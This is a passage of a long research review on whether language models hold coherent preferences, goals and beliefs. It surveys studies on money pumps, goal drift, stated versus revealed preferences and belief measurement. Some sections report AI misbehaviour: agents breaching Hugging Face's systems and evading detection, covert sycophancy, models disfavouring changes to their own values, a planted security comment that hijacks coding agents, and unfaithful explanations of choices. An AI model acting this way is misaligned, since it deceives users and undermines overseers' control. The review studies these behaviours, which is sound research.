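Goldstein describes an agent as something that considers the actions open to it and picks the one that best serves its desires, given its beliefs. A next-word predictor picks words likely to follow the text so far. If we ask it to choose an action, it gives a likely answer, which may not serve any particular set of desires. Goldstein argues that only the agent can satisfy decision theory.

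Forecasts show the problem most clearly. Suppose Ann and Ben are among several candidates for a job, and a model has to estimate each one's chance of getting it. The model gives some weight to each of three views of the contest.

| View | Weight | Ann | Ben | Ann or Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| View 2 | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| View 3 | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
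| *Likeliest answer* | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| *Weighted average* | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each view is consistent. But if the software always takes the most likely answer, the model will give Ann 30% and Ben 40%, as in view 1. It will output 30% for "Ann or Ben", because views 2 and 3 both give that figure and together outweigh view 1. Its answers then rate Ben as more likely to get the job than "Ann or Ben". A person with the same doubts would average the three views, and an average of consistent forecasts is also consistent.

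A bookmaker could profit from this. She sells the model two bets: for $30, one that pays $100 if Ann gets the job, and for $40, one that pays $100 if Ben does. She then buys from the model, for $30, a bet that pays $100 if either of them gets the job. The model has now spent $40 more than it has received. If Ann or Ben is hired, it collects $100 on one bet and pays out $100 on another, and if neither is hired, no bet pays, so it loses $40 in every case.

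The same thing can happen with preferences. Suppose the model gives 40% of its weight to the ranking A, B, C and 20% each to B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A. Rankings with 60% of the weight put A above B, so the model picks A over B. It also picks B over C and C over A, each with 60% of the weight. Majority votes in a committee of five can be circular in this way even when every member's ranking is consistent, as the Marquis de Condorcet pointed out in the eighteenth century.

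A system with circular preferences can be swindled through a series of trades called a money pump. Suppose a booking assistant prefers a seaside cottage with breakfast to the same cottage without breakfast, the cottage without breakfast to a city flat, and the city flat to the cottage with breakfast. It starts with a booking for the cottage with breakfast. A trader offers the flat in exchange for that booking and £1, and the assistant accepts. It then pays her £1 to swap the flat for the cottage without breakfast, and another £1 to swap that for the cottage with breakfast. The assistant preferred to make each swap, but it ends up with its original booking and £3 less, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

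The word "never" in Goldstein's title depends on the assumption that next-word predictors will remain uncertain, however large they get. If one ranking has more than half of the weight, every choice between two options will follow that ranking, and no cycle can appear as long as the software takes the likeliest answer. Goldstein's assumption is reasonable for pretraining, where a model has to allow for many different writers. But a developer who scores a model's forecasts against what happened rewards it for answering 21%, and a model that writes out its reasoning can calculate the average before it answers. So the argument shows that predicting text doesn't by itself make a system rational, but it gives less reason to think that further training can't bring a predictor closer to being rational.

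Goldstein points out that sampling makes the problem worse. If the software draws each answer at random with the 60–40 odds above, the three choices form a cycle 28% of the time ($0.6^3 + 0.4^3$). Tossing a coin for each choice would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

Goldstein cautions that the result holds when each question comes in a separate prompt, but may fail within one conversation. A capable model that can see it gave Ann 30% and Ben 40% can work out that "Ann or Ben" must be 70%, and an assistant that can see its last two swaps can refuse the next one. The argument therefore counts against the underlying model being an agent, but leaves room for an agent that lasts as long as the conversation. Goldstein compares such an agent to a "resolute" chooser, who sticks to earlier choices even when her present preferences favour something else, but leaves open whether such a chooser's preferences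 are really consistent.

Goldstein also suggests that people might use money pumps to take resources away from a dangerous AI. By the same reasoning, this would probably fail against any system that kept records of its trades and checked them.

### Would people pass?

People have circular preferences too. Goldstein cites a 1954 paper by Kenneth May, who asked 62 students to choose between imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen of them chose in a circle. They seem to have picked whichever partner was better on two of the three traits, which can produce a circle in the same way as majority voting in Condorcet's committee. These students clearly still had desires, so circular preferences don't show that someone has none.

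Goldstein accepts that a few preference cycles don't disqualify anyone, but thinks we explain them differently in people and language models. With people, we start from a set of beliefs and desires and add some noise, or a specific bias, to account for the lapses. A language model's token probabilities already explain every output, so we don't need to mention beliefs and desires.

This argument is less convincing than the one about cycles. A complete account of the students' brains would also explain every choice they made, and we'd still predict their next choice from what they wanted. The same was true of the coding agent that repaired the shop's website. The important measure is how often a model's choices fit a single ranking, and Goldstein suggests testing whether models are coherent as often as people are.

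### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, carried out the best-known test of this kind. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They then showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes, in both orders, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. To see whether the answers followed a ranking, they gave each outcome $x$ an average value $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, and looked for the numbers that best fitted the formula

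$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

$P(x \succ y)$ is the probability that the model chooses $x$ over $y$, and $\Phi$ is the standard bell-curve function that turns a distance into a probability. If the average values of $x$ and $y$ are 1 and 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time. The formula can't reproduce a cycle because each outcome has only one average value, so a close fit is evidence of a ranking.

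The fit improved as models became larger. In random sets of three outcomes, the share of cycles fell below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% if choices were made by coin toss. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results, as decision theory requires. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time.

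These results are strong evidence against the idea that a model's preferences are a set of unrelated answers. They also suggest that the largest models are rarely as undecided between rankings as Goldstein's example requires. But a consistent ranking can still be morally objectionable. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower values to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, especially their strong preferences. They add that this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values. A system with lasting goals might well value futures this way, but so might one trained on many stories about such systems.

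### More happiness or an alligator

Ajayi, Chowdhury and the philosopher Seth Lazar (2026) doubted that this test was hard enough, because it is often easy to fit numbers to a fixed set of choices. In *Incoherent Values?*, they checked whether models' preferences carried over to new cases. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote six variations on each, three worse and three better. One example, from the paper's slides, is "A human is happy for ten minutes". The worst version is a faint flicker of contentment, and the best is a happiness more intense than anything the person has ever felt. The researchers had models choose between each of the seven versions and 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. If a model values happiness, increasing the happiness should never make the model less likely to choose it over a given alternative.

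When models chose between two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. When the versions were compared with outside alternatives, the likelihood of choosing the outcome never fell as it improved in only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences. This figure ranged from 10.1% for a model without post-training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, for example, was less likely to choose a human's happiness over saving an alligator when the happiness was ordinary than when it was mild.

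If a dip like this crosses the halfway mark, the model's preferences form a cycle in which it prefers ordinary happiness to mild happiness, mild happiness to the alligator, and the alligator to ordinary happiness. The booking assistant's preferences have the same structure, with the city flat in place of the alligator.

The score can mislead in both directions, though. A fall from 95% to 90% fails the whole sequence, even though the model still prefers both versions to the alternative and a trader would have nothing to exploit. A model that chose the alligator every time would pass, because its choice rate would never fall. The average curves for Opus 4.6 were notably flat, so part of its high score may reflect a lack of response to the steps.

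Reasoning greatly helped the GPT-5.4 family, raising the smallest model's score from 25.3% to 58.2%, but it lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's from 79.5% to 70.7%. Size made less difference, and with reasoning on, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3%, higher than the larger GPT-5.4 at 58.6%. Ajayi and colleagues also found that models were least consistent on religion and personal freedom, and suggest that models reproduce the disagreements among the people who wrote their training text. This is plausible, but the study had only one set of variations on religion and three on personal freedom.

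### Choices with work attached

In both of these studies, nothing happened after the model chose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead had 20 models from ten providers start on whatever they picked. The models chose between a shorter and a longer batch of the same task, between two questions to answer, and between two pieces of professional work.

Some of the preferences are surprising. Models were more likely to choose the shorter batch when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. When models could choose between questions, nearly all of them most liked those that researchers had inferred from what models write when left to write freely, such as a question about what makes fungi so special. Models may prefer these questions simply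 because they find them easy.

Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, which Wang and colleagues call covert sycophancy. They estimate that models would choose a question with a high risk of an unwelcome answer over an otherwise similar question without that risk only about 14% of the time. If the novelist's assistant could choose its work, it might keep its promise not to flatter her by choosing to talk about something else.

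Wang and colleagues think training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences. For example, developers sell models partly to do tedious work, so they have no obvious reason to train an aversion to it. If this is right, it complicates the claim that a model has only the aims its developer and operator chose, though an unintended bad habit doesn't by itself amount to an aim.

Cycles became rarer as capability increased, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the share of cycles for choices between questions. But some weaker models often chose an option because of its place in the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B was the extreme case, with odds of 257 to 1 in favour of whichever piece of professional work came first, other things being equal. Without the most biased models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and only −0.25 for professional work, which could easily be chance.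 Wang and colleagues prefer to keep these models in, because choosing by position is incoherent whatever its cause. They are right if the aim is to find a reliable assistant, but the filtered figures are more informative about whether capable models have more consistent preferences once position bias is set aside. For professional work, those figures leave the question open.

The study had no human comparison, so we can't tell from it whether models would pass Goldstein's test. It is also hard to say what a model gives up by doing a task. The researchers cut off the professional work after 300 tokens, although the models hadn't been told this when they chose.

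### How these results can all be true

The same model could produce very few cycles in Mazeika and colleagues' study and many dips in *Incoherent Values?*, because random variation changes a model's choices more often when the options are close in value. Random sets of three from Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes mostly contain options that are far apart in value, while neighbouring steps in *Incoherent Values?* tend to differ only slightly. In the formula above, with both variances at 0.5, a model should choose the option with the higher average value 99.9% of the time when the two averages are 3 apart, but only 58% of the time when they are 0.2 apart.

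Imprecision can't be the whole explanation, because models ordered the steps almost perfectly when shown two at a time. They lost the order when each step was compared with an outside alternative in a separate prompt. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the wording of each comparison may prompt a different response, which fits Goldstein's reservation.

The disagreement about size is harder to resolve. Mazeika and colleagues and Wang and colleagues compared models of very different ability, while the clearest evidence in *Incoherent Values?* comes from three sizes of one recent family. A trend across a wide range can disappear within a narrow one. Developers also often train small models on the output of large ones, and Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that this makes the small ones more consistent. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small and old model, scored 60.0% on their test, slightly above GPT-5.4 with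 reasoning, so capability may make little difference on fine distinctions.

Users can expect a capable model to have much the same broad preferences across conversations, but its choice may vary when two options are nearly tied.

### Keeping to an assigned goal

Unlike a preference, a goal has to guide what a system does over time. Someone can go her whole life preferring to be fit without ever exercising. Researchers who study whether AI agents keep to their goals look for "goal drift", a gradual departure from the goal an agent was given.

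Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions told it to maximise profits, for example, while emails and news stories urged it to care about emissions instead. The researchers adopted Dennett's intentional stance and judged the agent by what it bought. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same simulation with a simpler score:

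$$GD = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{S - M}{T}$$

where $S$ is the money in shares that suit the assigned goal, $M$ is the money in shares that don't, and $T$ is the total. An agent with 80% of the fund in the right shares and 20% in the wrong ones has a drift score of 0.2.

All four models that Arike and colleagues tested drifted to some extent, though the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. Less than a year later, Menon and colleagues found practically no drift in newer models over 30 rounds of trading. They then had the newer models continue from the record of GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, even though the original instructions were still in their context. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across versions of the experiment.

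We would expect this from the slogan "optimised for coherence", since carrying on in the same manner is locally coherent. But GPT-5.1 was given the same record and went back to its instructions, so models don't always continue the earlier pattern. The setting matters too, as most of the models recovered from the bad start when the task was to order patients in a simulated emergency room.

Doing the same thing for a long time isn't enough to show that an agent is committed to a goal, because it may have failed to notice that circumstances have changed. When Menon and colleagues rewrote the instructions halfway through, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning carried on with the old goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested when people and models give up a goal for a better one. Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once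 in each.

Agents can also lose a goal in different ways. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes an intention that is missing from the later context from one that is still there but is no longer connected to what it was about. For example, a summary of the company assistant's earlier work might leave out the rule that it must not pay more than £5,000 without asking the finance director. Keeping a note of the rule can fix that. But if the note is still there and the assistant applies it to the wrong supplier, another copy won't help. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes another kind of drift, in which a temporary step replaces the main task. An agent that needs several facts to answer a question may keep searching for the one it has already found, because each search looks reasonable on its own.

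Developers can supply some of the missing persistence with software outside the model. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents jobs with a fixed quota, such as collecting a certain number of distinct items from a software project. The agents often stopped before finishing. When a separate program kept track of the remaining work, agents completed 25–50% of the jobs in settings where standard methods had completed none. The combined system keeps to its goal better, but much of the improvement comes from the program's tracking.

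The best sign that models have steadier preferences of their own comes from *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026). It reports that agents readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to abandon those two values. Nobody had assigned the values for the task, so they probably came from training. The study covered only three models and three pairs of values. It also shows how someone with access to the code could exploit a steady value by inventing a security problem in a comment, leading the agent to ignore its legitimate instructions.

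### Random and systematic errors

A model that fails might be pursuing the wrong goal or no goal in particular. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, try to distinguish these cases by dividing a model's errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the systematic part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Suppose a delivery will take 10 days. An assistant that estimates 14 days every time has an average squared error of 16, all from bias. Another assistant says 8 days half the time and 16 days the other half. Its average estimate is 12, so its squared bias is 4, its variance is 16 and its total error is 20. Variance is 80% of that total, so Hägele and colleagues would call its errors 80% incoherent.

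Researchers gave models the same questions and coding tasks many times, and found that variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder problems need more thought, but even among repeated attempts at the same problem, the longer ones were less consistent, though about as accurate. Larger models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions, but not on the hardest ones. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, but an agent can't do this with actions it can't undo, such as sending an email.

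Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their measurements don't fully support this, because errors can vary even when the goal is stable. A golfer whose putts miss sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right is still aiming at the hole every time. Consistent errors, or bias, don't prove that a model has a wrong goal either, since a student who always gets the same chemistry question wrong has probably just misunderstood the chemistry. Separating bias from variance measures how predictable a model's failures are, but we need other evidence to determine what the model was aiming at.

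In their tasks, the correct answer and the intended goal were the same. They also make a serious exception for cases where developers reward the wrong thing. As models improve, they expect systematic error to dominate in those cases, because better models will get better at whatever training rewarded. Flattery may be an example, since an assistant that praises every weak chapter is making a highly consistent mistake.

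### Describing the Hugging Face incident

In 2026, OpenAI models breached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models' behavior didn't look erratic, but people disagree about whether it showed that they had goals.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks goals are the right way to explain recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. He uses words such as "seek" and "try" as shorthand for a mechanism, as we might say that a plant seeks sunlight. In his account, models pick up goals from the human writing they imitate, and after reinforcement learning they keep acting as if rewards were still coming. To predict what a model will do, he suggests asking what a rational goal-seeker would do in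 its place, which doesn't require any claim about consciousness.

In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), Ken Archer and Nobel Suhendra call language models "plot extenders", which continue whatever course of events the context has set in motion. They argue that a person whose plan runs into trouble can step back and ask whether it still makes sense, but a model can't, and so can never take responsibility for a plan as its own. When an agent pursues a task to absurd lengths, they think it is showing the limits of its intelligence rather than going rogue.

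These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Bengio doesn't claim that the plans were the models' own, and Archer and Suhendra don't deny that a model can follow a plan through many steps. An interpretationist could accept Bengio's explanation and leave the question of whose plans they were to Keshet and Shea. Bengio's description is more useful to engineers who have to prevent breaches, because it gives them a reason to expect a blocked agent to look for another way in.

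But "the agent was seeking a reward" is easy to say afterwards, and it could fit almost any behaviour because Bengio describes some of the rewards as vague. Researchers could adapt Berger and Dung's test for role play and run it in a safe simulation. If the agent is seeking a reward, its behaviour should change when they change what earns a high score. If it is continuing a story about a break-in, it should become less likely to attempt one when they remove everything that suggests such a story. They could also tell the agent halfway through that the task had been cancelled because its purpose no longer made sense. If the agent stopped, or asked what its user really needed, that would be evidence against Archer and Suhendra's claim that models can't question a plan.

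Even the strongest result from such a test would show only that a goal lasted for one task. An agent can pursue a goal ruthlessly for several hours and retain no trace of it the next day.

### What would show a lasting goal

*A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that most current systems respond to prompts without keeping stable goals across interactions. To show that a particular model is an exception, researchers would have to find the same goal in many separate conversations, with no record carried over between them.

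Suppose researchers suspect that a coding model has a lasting goal of protecting people's privacy. They could start several hundred separate conversations that never mention privacy, each with a task whose easiest solution exposes customers' addresses. A model with the goal should avoid exposing them by whatever means suit the task, perhaps masking the addresses in one program and asking the owner for permission in another. It should accept extra work to do so, and the amount it accepts should rise steadily with the number of customers at risk, without the dips that Ajayi and colleagues found. The behaviour should also persist when the wording or the character changes.

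The model should stop masking the addresses, however, when it learns that they are invented, because then nobody's privacy is at stake. If it keeps masking them, it has probably learned a habit triggered by the word "address." Researchers could also alter the model's internal states. If altering one state removed the concern for privacy in all these situations but left the model's programming skill intact, that would be good evidence that the state carried the goal.

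A goal that a user assigns needs a different test, because it normally reaches the next conversation through a stored record. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes several things that can persist in an AI agent, including the conversation, an unfinished task, memories of earlier events, learned skills and permission to act. Each can last without the others. If an agent resumes a job on Tuesday from a file it wrote on Monday, we know only that the file lasted. To find out what the agent contributes, researchers could change one line of the file so that it contradicts the rest. An agent that keeps track of the goal to some extent should notice the conflict and either ask about it or infer the original job from the other lines. If the agent follows the altered line, whoever can edit the file can give it a different goal.

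## Whether what models say predicts what they do

Most users can't edit an agent's files or alter its internal states to find out what its goals are. They have to rely on its statements about how likely something is, which values matter most to it, or why it recommended one option over another. These statements help a user plan only if they match what the agent does. To check this, researchers first need a way to measure what a model believes.

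### Measuring a belief

Economists often measure people's beliefs with bets. If a woman can win a dollar by betting on either rain or snow tomorrow, and she chooses rain, she thinks rain is more likely. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) doubt that this works for language models, which can't collect their winnings and may not care about money. Because researchers can observe and alter everything inside a model, Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking there for a representation of truth, meaning a way the model marks sentences as true or false and uses those marks in producing its text.

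They set four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the marks are mostly right on subjects that the model should know about.
- Coherence: the marks fit together, so that if "the shop is open" counts as true, "the shop is not open" counts as false.
- Uniformity: the model marks truth in the same way across subjects, such as geography and medicine.
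- Use: the marks affect what the model writes.

Suppose a company has a model interview job applicants, and the model says it rejected a man because he lacked experience. If researchers could read its beliefs, they could check whether it really thought so or was relying on something else, such as his race.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a simpler measure that needs only the model's next-token probabilities. They ask a question of the form "Is it the case that...?" and add up the probabilities of all the replies that agree, such as "yes" and "indeed", to get $A$. The replies that disagree give $D$. The strength of the belief is then

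$$\frac{A}{A + D}$$

Suppose we ask a model whether a product will launch on time. It gives 42% of its probability to replies that mean yes, 18% to replies that mean no, and the other 40% to replies such as "As an AI, I can't predict that". If we leave out that 40%, its strength of belief is 0.42 / 0.60, or 70%.

This definition allows a model to believe at 70% that the launch will be on time and at 45% that it will be late, though the two add up to more than 100%. Hofweber and colleagues think that whether this is a fault depends on how developers trained the model. Pretraining rewards a model for matching text, and the internet is full of contradictions, so a model with contradictory states may be doing what it was trained to do. They conclude that the states of a purely pretrained model aren't beliefs, because a false belief is defective and these states can be false without being defective.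 In the same way, a man who imagines he is a head chef hasn't made a mistake, as he would have if he falsely believed it. Training that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard for a model's states, though raters can reward only what they think is true.

If we judge beliefs by how close they are to the truth, the philosopher James Joyce's argument for consistent probabilities applies. We can measure how far a set of beliefs is from the truth by adding up their squared errors. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that a launch will be on time and a 45% probability that it will be late. These beliefs score $0.3^2 + 0.45^2 = 0.293$ if the launch is on time and $0.7^2 + 0.55^2 = 0.793$ if it is late. Beliefs of 62.5% and 37.5%, which add up to 100%, score 0.281 and 0.781, so they are closer to the truth in both cases. Joyce proved that for every inconsistent set of probabilities,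 there is a consistent set that is closer to the truth whatever happens.

Hofweber and colleagues accept that their measure would fail for a model that lies. It also can't show whether a model's words match its actions, because it is based on what the model would say.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, don't treat any single answer as the model's belief. They treat the belief as a hidden quantity that every answer reflects imperfectly, much as a doctor infers an infection from a temperature, a cough and a blood test. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases of each of three kinds:

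- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given survey data such as age and blood pressure
- whether a certain player is a werewolf in Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles, given the transcript so far
- which of two versions of a social science experiment produced the higher average result

The model received 16 separate prompts for each case. Three asked how likely something was, as a number, as a range or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 asked for a decision under one of four rules, each worded in three ways. For example, one prompt told the model to screen the patient if the chance of disease was at least 33.3%. Another said that missing the disease was twice as bad as a needless screening. A third offered a bet that won 2 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise.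 If $p$ is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when $2p > 1 - p$, or when $p$ is above one third. A consistent decision-maker would therefore switch to "yes" at the same probability in all three prompts.

Smolin and Wilder linked each yes-or-no answer to the hidden belief $z$ by the formula

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1 - P(\text{yes})} = \alpha + \beta \log\frac{z}{1 - z}$$

Each prompt has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which set where the model switches from "no" to "yes" and how sharply. Because $\beta$ must be positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without a restriction like this, a complicated enough formula could encode any behaviour in a single number.

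They then took new cases, inferred the belief from the three answers about likelihood, and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse. They measured success partly by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the prediction ranks a random patient the model chose to screen above a random patient it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For the most capable models, the AUC was above 0.90. A related measure, which also covers answers other than yes and no, ranged from 0.8 to 0.95 for highly capable models and was much lower for weak ones. Adding a second hidden quantity made no detectable difference.

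Smolin and Wilder also tested whether the formula could predict answers in new situations. They fitted it on two of the three wordings and predicted answers to the third, and did the same with the three kinds of case. The AUC stayed close to 1 for the most capable models, but weaker models became much harder to predict.

The most useful result for an ordinary user is that asking for a probability in a single prompt worked almost as well as using all the other answers, at least in the best models. The stated probability alone gave over 90% of the improvement over guessing that those answers gave together. If they scored 0.90, which is 0.40 better than guessing, the probability alone would score at least 0.86.

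Weaker models' stated probabilities were less informative, and the wording of a decision affected them more. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act under an equivalent rule. If a weak model estimates a 30% chance of disease for one patient and 10% for another, it is more likely to screen the first. But it may not screen that patient when told to screen everyone above 20%.

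These results are hard to explain by local coherence, because the model gave its probability and its decision in separate contexts and so couldn't make the decision fit the probability. From Goldstein's argument in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, we would expect conflicts in exactly this setting, although ranking patients consistently is easier than giving probabilities that add up to 100%. Keshet could reply that a good thermometer's readings also predict whether the heating will come on. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

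The decisions were also only text. No patient was screened or sent home, and each decision took a single reply. The study therefore shows that a model's stated probabilities predict its recommendations. It is still unknown whether they also predict what an agent does over several hours with a browser and a company's files.

Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's belief about a case depends partly on what it has just written. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases of each kind, then give a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from which piece of reasoning the model was continuing. This fits the suggestion that some beliefs belong to a conversation rather than to the model's weights. A stated probability is therefore most informative about decisions that follow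 the same reasoning. If a doctor asks a model for a probability in one conversation and a recommendation in another, the two answers may rest on different arguments.

### Naming the reason for a choice

A model whose probabilities predict its decisions may still explain them incorrectly. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested this with invented choices between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four features rated low, medium or high, such as efficacy, adherence, safety and durability for a drug. Each option was better than the other on at least one feature, and the model had to pick one option and name the feature that mattered most.

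Freedman and Toni fitted weights to each model's choices on 400 problems and used them to predict its choices on 100 others:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{1 - P(A)} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

Here $d_f$ is how many levels better option A is on feature $f$, and $\beta_f$ is the weight of that feature. Suppose the weights are 1 for efficacy, 0.8 for safety and 0.5 for durability, and $\beta_0$ is zero. Drug A is two levels better on efficacy and one level better on durability, but one level worse on safety. The total is 2 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 1.7, so the model should choose A about 85% of the time, mainly because of efficacy. If it chooses A and says durability mattered most, its explanation doesn't match the pattern of its choices.

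They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning. The weights predicted 80.4% of the choices, but the models named the most influential feature, according to the weights, only 61.0% of the time. The models weren't naming features at random, since they almost never named an irrelevant feature, such as the thickness of the border on the drug's label, when the researchers replaced durability with one.

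Some of the mismatches are harmless, since naming either efficacy or safety is reasonable if the two contributed almost equally. The named feature differed from the inferred one in 42.0% of the quarter of cases where the top two features were closest, and in 11.0% of the quarter where they were furthest apart. But near-ties don't explain all of the mismatches. In 314 cases where the named and inferred features differed, Freedman and Toni removed one or the other from the problem and asked the model again. Removing the inferred feature changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the named feature changed it in 36.0%. The weights were therefore far from perfect as a guide to the model's choices, but better than its own explanation.

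Extended reasoning made the explanations of three of the four model families more accurate on all three subjects. Ministral's became less accurate, but its reasoning version is a separately trained model, so something other than reasoning may have caused the drop. Accuracy ranged from 36.8% on software, for GPT-5-nano without reasoning, to 85.2% on policies, for GPT-5-mini with reasoning.

Freedman and Toni call what they found "superficial belief", after the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view that believing something consists of having stable patterns of outward behaviour. They claim only a weak version of superficial belief, because the patterns hold within one simple kind of choice and the models can only partly report them.

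### Beliefs under pressure

Nobody tried to change the model's mind in either of these experiments. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models protect core beliefs as people do. They define a core belief as one that many others depend on, so people protect it even when they can't answer an argument against it. The researchers tried to persuade eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026 of five falsehoods: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landings were fake, that evolution is false, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 5.

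They didn't offer any evidence for the falsehoods. Instead, they used four kinds of pressure:

- They argued that the model couldn't know anything, since it had only absorbed training data that it couldn't check.
- They appealed to friendship and asked it to trust the user.
- They turned its earlier concessions against it.
- They criticised its style of arguing, for example by accusing it of always finding a graceful way to avoid committing itself.

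A model counted as giving way if it asserted the falsehood or openly suspended judgement. Every model gave way on at least one path. The older ones typically lasted between three and eight turns, and appeals to friendship and trust were enough to make all of them give way. Some newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted these appeals and pointed out the manipulation. They gave way later, after conceding that they couldn't prove their own reasoning sound and then accepting that they therefore couldn't reject any particular claim.

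The experiment shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. Sokol and colleagues counted a failure if it occurred in at least one of five runs, so a model that failed once is counted the same as one that failed every time. They also didn't test people in the same conversations, and people might respond similarly. A philosophy student might admit in a seminar that she can't refute the sceptic and must suspend judgement, but still act on her ordinary beliefs afterwards, such as by trusting the timetable for her train home.

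It is also unclear whether the models changed their beliefs or only their words. One of the prompts told the model to state plainly, without caveats, that the true claim was false, so a model that complied may only have been following instructions. After GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, it described ships fading into the haze instead of dipping below the horizon. It may have been applying a new belief to a related question, but it could equally have been making up a story. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest examining the model's internals at the moment it begins to agree with the false claim.

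We could also test behaviour by asking a model that has agreed that the Earth is flat to write a program that calculates the length of a flight from London to Sydney. If the program treats the Earth as a sphere, then in Friedman and Duede's terms, the model accepted the flat-Earth claim for the purposes of the conversation without believing it. Whatever the program does, someone who read only the end of such a conversation would struggle to predict what the same model would say about the Earth in a new one.

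### General principles and particular cases

Economists distinguish stated preferences, what people say they prefer, from revealed preferences, what their choices show. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied this distinction to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked 23 general questions, each with ten rewordings, and then posed specific choices that tested the same principles. A model that endorsed a principle 90% of the time in general but followed it in 50% of the specific cases had a gap of 0.4. The average gap was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini.

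These figures probably overstate the inconsistency. For example, GPT-4.1 said it was morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to swerve a car into one person to save five pedestrians, but refused to swerve into two, which Gu and colleagues count as a deviation. But someone can consistently accept one death to save five and refuse to accept two, and the stated principle is too general to settle how many deaths are acceptable.

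In a more worrying example about dating, the model played a man called Peter and chose a very attractive partner over a richer one. When the researchers replaced Peter with a woman called Kate and left everything else essentially the same, it chose the richer partner. Playing a part may explain the choice, but when asked for its reasons, the model cited compatibility and stability and didn't mention that Kate was a woman, the one thing that had made the difference. Freedman and Toni's models made the same kind of mistake about drugs and software.

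Gu and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but left it out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, though it did choose in the specific cases. Researchers may attribute a principle to a model that has none if they force every model to pick a side, but if they leave out the neutral models, their results may not apply to models in general.

### What happens when a model can answer "it depends"

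Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much difference neutral answers make. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values in pairs, such as truthfulness and privacy, and ranked the values by how often each one won. They then ranked the same values by the models' choices in 3,000 detailed dilemmas. Spearman's rank correlation compares the two rankings:

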